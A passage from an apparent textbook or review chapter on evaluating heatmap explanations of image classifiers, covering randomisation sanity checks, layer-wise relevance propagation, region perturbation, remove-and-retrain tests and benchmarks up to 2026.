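In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several other methods that modify the backward pass. They used 200 ImageNet photographs, mainly with VGG-16 and a 50-layer ResNet. The deconvnet and all the other methods except DeepLIFT produced maps that were insensitive to the weights of the later layers.

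Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation is therefore more sensitive to this randomisation than the original results suggested. Nie and colleagues likewise found that randomising only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 blurred the guided map.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) measured the deconvnet's insensitivity by randomising VGG-16's last three layers and comparing the maps from before and after. In the table, 1 means that the two maps are identical by that measure.

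| Measure of similarity | Deconvnet | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of edges in the map | 0.985 | 0.188 |
| Rank correlation of the pixels | 0.999 | 0.416 |
| Structural similarity index | 0.481 | 0.353 |

The pixels in the deconvnet's map kept almost exactly the same order when the final layers were random. The methods differ much less on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. The choice of measure therefore affects how badly the deconvnet does, but the first two results are hard to reconcile with a map that explains the class score.

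### When different signals end up the same

Sixt and colleagues proved why some modified methods fail to distinguish between classes. Certain rules, including one common version of LRP, multiply the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices generally gives a product that turns every signal into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change only the strength of the map, not its pattern, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength.

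This can happen quickly. Suppose each layer takes a pair of values and replaces each value with two thirds of itself plus one third of the other. Three layers turn (1, 0) into (0.52, 0.48) and (0, 1) into (0.48, 0.52), so two pairs with nothing in common become almost the same. If one of the two weights of one third were negative, the results would stay perpendicular through any number of layers. This is why Sixt and colleagues stress that negative values are important for keeping classes apart.

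They measured the effect by starting the backward pass from two random signals and comparing their directions layer by layer. For most modified methods, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached at least 0.99. The gradient does not converge in this way, and neither did DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

The theorem by Sixt and colleagues doesn't cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Both methods use the network's ordinary weights, including negative ones, and their additional ReLU means the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues to explain the similar defect in these two methods.

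The defect could go unnoticed because most images in the usual test collections contain one kind of object. If only a dog is visible, a map of the dog looks like a good explanation of the "dog" score, and few people ask for a map of the "cat" score. Sixt and colleagues add that insensitivity to the later layers may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local details can be predictive and there is usually no competing object.

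### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map that changes little when the network is randomised may still be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use handwritten digits as an example. The digit is the only object in the image, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. The similarity then reflects the task more than the method.

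They designed tasks in which training should change what the network responds to. One network learned to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Others received images with both a digit and a shape, and learned to identify one or the other. In a third task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the class. In all three tasks, guided maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. In the last two, the guided maps also highlighted the relevant object in the examples, as the gradient maps did.

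These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. But they don't show that it can separate classes within one network, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks and traced back either the predicted class or the correct one. A network trained to identify the espresso can learn to filter out baboons in its convolutional layers, whichever class score the backward pass starts from. This fits Nie and colleagues' account of partial recovery.

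*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Noise that differs from one map to the next gives an SSIM close to zero, so a method that produced random pixels would get an excellent score. The gradient may therefore score better than it should because its maps are speckled.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change further up can make the class score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave out the grass both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into another unit through random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's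 contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the probability of the second group's contribution being larger is at most about 3%. In ResNets, the connections that bypass a randomised layer also preserve part of the class scores.

Guided backpropagation did poorly in randomisation tests but better than the gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map ranked highest. This contradiction prompted their work, though they still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the network's weights affect the map at all.

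Zheng and colleagues doubt that strong activations explain why guided maps survive randomisation of the upper layers' weights. In VGG-16, they traced back only the strongest 10% of a layer's active units, and then only the weakest 10%. The two maps differed for lower layers but not for higher ones. When they set most of the upper layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. The maps can therefore depend on the upper layers, but randomising the weights preserves the picture, as expected from the averaging argument.

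Two heatmaps can also look alike when the computations behind them differ. *Playing the network backward* describes a backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even where their heatmaps remained similar. The result applies to gradients and LRP rather than the deconvnet, and the difference it measures is not visible to someone who has only the heatmap.

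Despite these objections, the original problem remains that two classes get almost the same map in one trained network. *CASE* (2025) treats this as a separate failure from insensitivity to the weights and reports it for many methods that build heatmaps from activations, so modified backward passes are not the only cause.

### What a reconstruction was meant to show

Another defence is that Zeiler and Fergus built the deconvnet to show what excites a hidden unit, not to explain why the classifier chose a class. Recovering part of the image is a good result for that purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly attributes each failure of a method to a question that the method was not designed to answer.

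This defence works against the complaint about classes, since a hidden unit's activation belongs to no particular class. It is less convincing for the deep units that Zeiler and Fergus most wanted to understand. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's house experiment, another unit gave almost the same picture. A random network, whose units have learned nothing, also gives sharp pictures.

The details missing from a reconstruction are more informative than those it recovers. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the guided map from a VGG-16 with random weights reproduces the whole photograph, while the map from a trained one loses the leaves and branches around a bird. They conclude that guided maps show which information from the image the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is.

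One test was to feed guided maps back into a classifier, an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, as if they were images. The evidence for the class stayed much the same for some photographs and changed a great deal for others. The network classified the original photographs in the first group more accurately. The maps therefore contain information relevant to the network's answers, at least when they start from the class it chose.

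But information the network uses can be evidence for several classes at once. The outline of the cat in a guided map, for example, could support both "tabby" and another kind of cat. To find out why VGG-16 preferred "tabby", one would have to trace the difference between the two class scores.

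## Which heatmaps find the pixels the classifier uses?

Even a heatmap that changes with the class and the network's weights can give its highest values to pixels that hardly affect the class score. To check for this, researchers destroy the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square over every part of a photograph, whereas in these tests researchers use the heatmap to choose which pixels to destroy.

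### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues call their version of the test region perturbation. They divide the image into small regions and sort these by their heatmap values. Then they destroy the highest-ranked region, run the classifier again, destroy the next region as well, and so on for L steps. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

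AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_k ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger AOPC means the score fell sooner or further.

For example, suppose a class score starts at 10 and drops to 6, 4 and 3 as one heatmap's top three regions are removed in turn. The falls from the original score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, so the AOPC is 17/4 = 4.25. A second heatmap ranks the same three regions in a different order, and the score drops to 9, 7 and 3. Its AOPC is 11/4 = 2.75, which is lower because the most damaging regions are removed later. The test uses only the order of the regions, so it can compare methods whose values have different units.

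### Sensitivity, deconvolution and relevance propagation

Samek and colleagues used the test to compare sensitivity maps and deconvolution with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the class score one layer at a time. In its simplest form, each unit hands its share down in proportion to what its inputs contributed in the forward pass:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight connecting unit i to unit j.

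In the small network, filter A contributes 4 to the class score of 2 and filter B contributes −2, and these contributions are their shares. Filter A's share goes to its position 4, where the activation came entirely from pixel 4, so pixel 4 gets the whole share. Filter B's share goes to its position 2, where pixel 2 contributed −1 and pixel 3 contributed 3 to an activation of 2. So pixel 2 gets −1/2 of −2, which is 1, and pixel 3 gets 3/2 of −2, which is −3. The result is (0, 1, −3, 4, 0), the same as gradient times input.

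*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes gradient times input as LRP with the simplest rule in every layer. This rule divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions. When contributions cancel, the sum can come close to zero, which makes the shares very large. Samek and colleagues tested two variants of LRP. One keeps the sum away from zero by adding a constant ε to its size. The other, αβ-LRP, normalizes the positive and negative contributions separately.

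The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which contains photographs of objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain photographs of scenes. It replaced 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels in each image with random values, altering 15.7% of the image's area, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. All heatmaps explained the class that the network had predicted.

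LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat a random order of regions. Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than random order. The differences were much smaller for scenes than for ImageNet, probably because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

Samek and colleagues attribute the SUN397 result to the classifier, which was trained on MIT Places. SUN397 photographs differ from those training images, so training had not properly constrained the local variations in the class score that derivatives measure. They expect deconvolution and LRP to suffer less because these methods capture more global features. This would explain why the sensitivity maps were noisy, but not why they did worse than random order, which pure noise should match. Training a second network on SUN397 would have tested the explanation,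 but they deliberately used other researchers' networks unchanged.

The test is also poorly suited to sensitivity analysis, because it replaces whole regions with arbitrary content. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. Its low score is therefore good evidence against using sensitivity analysis to find the regions a prediction depends on, but the score doesn't show that the derivatives are wrong.

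The five people who ran the comparison had all helped to invent LRP, and region perturbation generalises a test from the paper that introduced LRP. They reply that nothing in the test favours LRP's way of dividing up a score, and that they kept the LRP settings from the earlier paper instead of tuning them. They also left out gradient times input, which is a more serious gap. Without it, we can't tell how much of LRP's advantage comes from its special rules and how much from taking the pixel values into account.

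"Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned" also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, on the assumption that a good heatmap is simple. For ImageNet, the compressed images averaged 177 kB for sensitivity analysis, 164 kB for deconvolution and 154 kB for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The smaller files confirm that the LRP maps were less noisy, but they don't show that LRP found the pixels the classifier uses, since a blank image would be smaller still.

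### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues had evaluated their saliency maps differently, by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. They sampled the object's colours from the most salient 5% of an image's pixels and the background's colours from the least salient 30%. A standard segmentation algorithm then used these samples to assign every pixel to the object or the background, and they drew a box around the largest connected group of object pixels. They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes.

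Simonyan and colleagues' top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The winner had learned from images with boxes drawn around the objects, while their network had seen only class labels. Their entry from the previous year had an error of 50.0%, even though it had learned from boxes. Part of the 46.4% is also unrelated to the heatmaps, because a guess needs both the right class and a good box, and the network's five guesses missed the right class in 17.7% of validation images.

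This is an impressive result for a single backward pass, but it is partly due to the colour segmentation. Simonyan and colleagues added this step because they expected a saliency map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The segmentation could fill in the rest of a dog from a few salient pixels on its face.

A heatmap can also find the object without finding what the classifier used. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that marks every stroke locates the digit, but it doesn't explain why the classifier didn't answer 8. The evidence for that includes the gaps on the left side, which are background. Likewise, for the network that recognised huskies by the snow, an accurate heatmap would fail a localisation test, while a misleading one that outlined the dog could pass. Region perturbation would rank the accurate heatmap higher, provided that destroying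 the snow lowers the network's husky score as expected.

### Removing pixels and training again

A classifier isn't trained on photographs full of random squares, so its score may fall because the image is unlike its training data rather than because evidence is missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

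Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network after each removal. It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the heatmap. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each percentage.

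Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining in a small experiment, using generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They fitted a linear model, then removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and they began removing the useful ones.

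The table shows the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. The edge filter, like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, does not depend on the network.

| How pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% |
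| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% |
| Squared SmoothGrad, gradient | 11.09% | 12.40% |
| Squared SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | 15.53% | 5.21% |

Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when 10% of the pixels were removed (72.29% accuracy against 72.65% on ImageNet). *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed using guided backpropagation.

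The gradient's result does not apply directly to sensitivity scores, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed derivatives. Pixels with large negative derivatives therefore came last. When they squared the derivatives, which gives the sensitivity score, the ranking improved, but only to slightly better than random.

Squaring helped far more when combined with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. Ordinary SmoothGrad did very badly. The new networks still reached 65.02% accuracy on Birdsnap with 90% of the pixels removed, almost as much as with intact photographs. Squaring each derivative before averaging lowered this to 12.40%.

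Squared SmoothGrad works well partly because squaring the derivatives before averaging them stops those with opposite signs from cancelling, as they did in the average for Madrid's electricity demand. The result is the average sensitivity score over a neighbourhood of the image. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the derivatives across the noisy copies, was about as successful. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the two methods nearly agree when the average derivative is small, as Hooker and colleagues found for many images.

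Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because squaring a single gradient, which involves no averaging, helped only a little. Hooker and colleagues left the question open, but they did notice that both successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

### What the removal tests reward

The shape of the removed area strongly affects a retrained network's accuracy. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds. A retrained network reached an accuracy of 71% when they removed pixels at random, but only 28% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice used any information about a network. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of the picture intact.

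Heatmaps with large, connected patches therefore do better on ROAR. Song and colleagues confirmed this by slightly blurring heatmaps before the test. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it can't add information about what the network does, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The advantage of connected patches may explain some of squared SmoothGrad's success, but it is hard to say how much because Hooker and colleagues had no random rectangle among their controls.

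A second problem is that the holes can reveal the answer. Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, and removing those pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A new network can learn to use the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad result. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on only the shapes of the holes for CIFAR-10. When the holes came from one method's heatmaps, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

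They fix this by making the holes hard to see. They fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. The filled images look natural enough that retraining hardly changes how the methods rank. For eight methods, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed filling colour. Skipping the retraining reduced computing time by about 99%.

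On this test, called ROAD, plain guided backpropagation still did badly, but its squared SmoothGrad version was among the best methods. ROAD still favors connected patches, though. Blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

Even among natural-looking fillings, the choice of filling can change which heatmap scores best. In the small network, covering pixel 2 lowers the score more than covering pixel 5 if the cover is black, which agrees with gradient times input. If the cover is grey, covering pixel 5 lowers it more, which agrees with the sensitivity scores. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that, for a photograph of a flamingo, changing only the replacement image changed which of two heatmaps scored better.

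### Is a retrained network still the same network?

Like the retraining test of Shah and colleagues, ROAR avoids strange images but tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. This seems right, but the result is harder to interpret if accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose either of two features is enough to recognise a cat, and the original network uses only the first. A perfect heatmap will mark only that feature, but once it is removed, a new network can learn to use the second, which makes the heatmap appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove pixels in several stages so that a sharp drop in accuracy can reveal such duplicate features.

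*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes the objection more general. The original network might have answered differently if it had been trained on images like the altered ones, but then it would be a different model. If someone wants to know how a deployed classifier reacts to a covered road sign, its reaction to a strange image is what matters. ROAR is more useful for finding which pixels carry information about the class.

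As a compromise, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, briefly fine-tune an existing network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. They then divide each test image into 16 patches, blank these one at a time, and compute the rank correlation between the drop in the class score and the heatmap's total for each patch. The correlation is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order. The choice of blanked patches doesn't depend on the image, so it can't reveal the class, and the same network can be used to test every heatmap method.

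The additional training changed the network only a little. The probability it gave the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, whereas two different architectures differed by 0.133. The main drawback is that 16 patches are too coarse to show whether a heatmap is right within a patch.

On a 50-layer ResNet, the best of the methods that work for any network reached a correlation of only 0.25. SmoothGrad worsened the results of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. Almost all methods worked better when tracing back the class score than when tracing back the softmax probability.

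Hesse and colleagues also found that the better methods lost accuracy when they took absolute values, which seems to contradict Hooker's finding that squaring helps. The difference may depend on how much of the image is removed. In a test that removes more and more of the image, absolute values did best when the heatmap came from the intact photograph. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the heatmap after every step, the signed versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients did best. So the sign seems to be informative for modest changes, and the size of a value more informative once much of the image is gone. The comparison doesn't show whether this holds for sensitivity analysis itself, because it included the plain gradient only with absolute values.

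Findings also conflict on whether better classifiers have better heatmaps. Samek and colleagues saw the AOPC rise with accuracy as a network trained on CIFAR-10, and suggested that heatmaps could help to judge a network without labelled images. But doubling a network's class scores would double its AOPC without changing any of its answers. Scaling the scores doesn't affect Hesse and colleagues' rank correlation, which tended to be lower for more accurate networks when they compared different ImageNet networks.

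### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent test of deconvolution controls what the classifier learns. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the class. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, was 0.92 on images of the same kind but 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative.

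A good heatmap should therefore emphasise the watermark more for the first group than for the second. Clark and colleagues tried deconvolution, integrated gradients, a related gradient method and two versions of LRP. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. For deconvolution, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% of the variation in this ratio across all networks. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% of the variation between the first two groups.

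Heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that heatmaps follow conspicuous structures in the image rather than what the model has learned. However, an unfamiliar watermark may disrupt a network, and these networks were slightly less accurate when it was present. But a plain edge filter again produced similar pictures, which makes the result hard to explain by disruption alone.

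Networks retrained with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, were about as accurate as before. Deconvolution still emphasised the watermark, which suggests that it responds to sharp edges, but the ε version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area received without a watermark. This fits the earlier observation that methods based on pixel values depend on which brightness zero represents.

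Benchmarks that include the plain gradient mostly use it as a baseline. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods, including saliency maps, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, on a convolutional network and seven kinds of vision transformer. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the architecture, so results from convolutional networks, including those of Samek and Hooker, may not carry over to transformers. One common measure of faithfulness barely distinguished between the methods.

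Two measures can also rank heatmaps differently within a single benchmark. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) evaluated heatmaps on 752 ImageNet photographs. In one set of results, the highest value lay on the object in 79.3% of cases for saliency maps and 84.5% for SmoothGrad. On the fidelity measure, saliency maps scored 0.093, which is low, and SmoothGrad scored about zero. Smoothing thus made the maps better at pointing to objects but no more faithful to the network, which agrees with what Hooker and Hesse found.

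LRP and methods derived from it still compare well with other methods. In *Playing the network backward*, a modified αβ-LRP located objects better than every other method tested on a vision transformer. *MambaLIFT* (2026) adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, a newer type of image network, and beats an LRP method in a perturbation test. The paper runs the test with two replacements for the perturbed pixels, average colour and a blurred image, because the results depend on the replacement.

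None of these studies updates Samek's comparison. Clark and colleagues tested deconvolution but not the plain gradient, while Nishankar and colleagues tested the plain gradient but left out deconvolution and guided backpropagation. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* benchmarks the methods researchers use most often to explain deep networks for brain scans, including guided backpropagation, and reports systematic failures among them.
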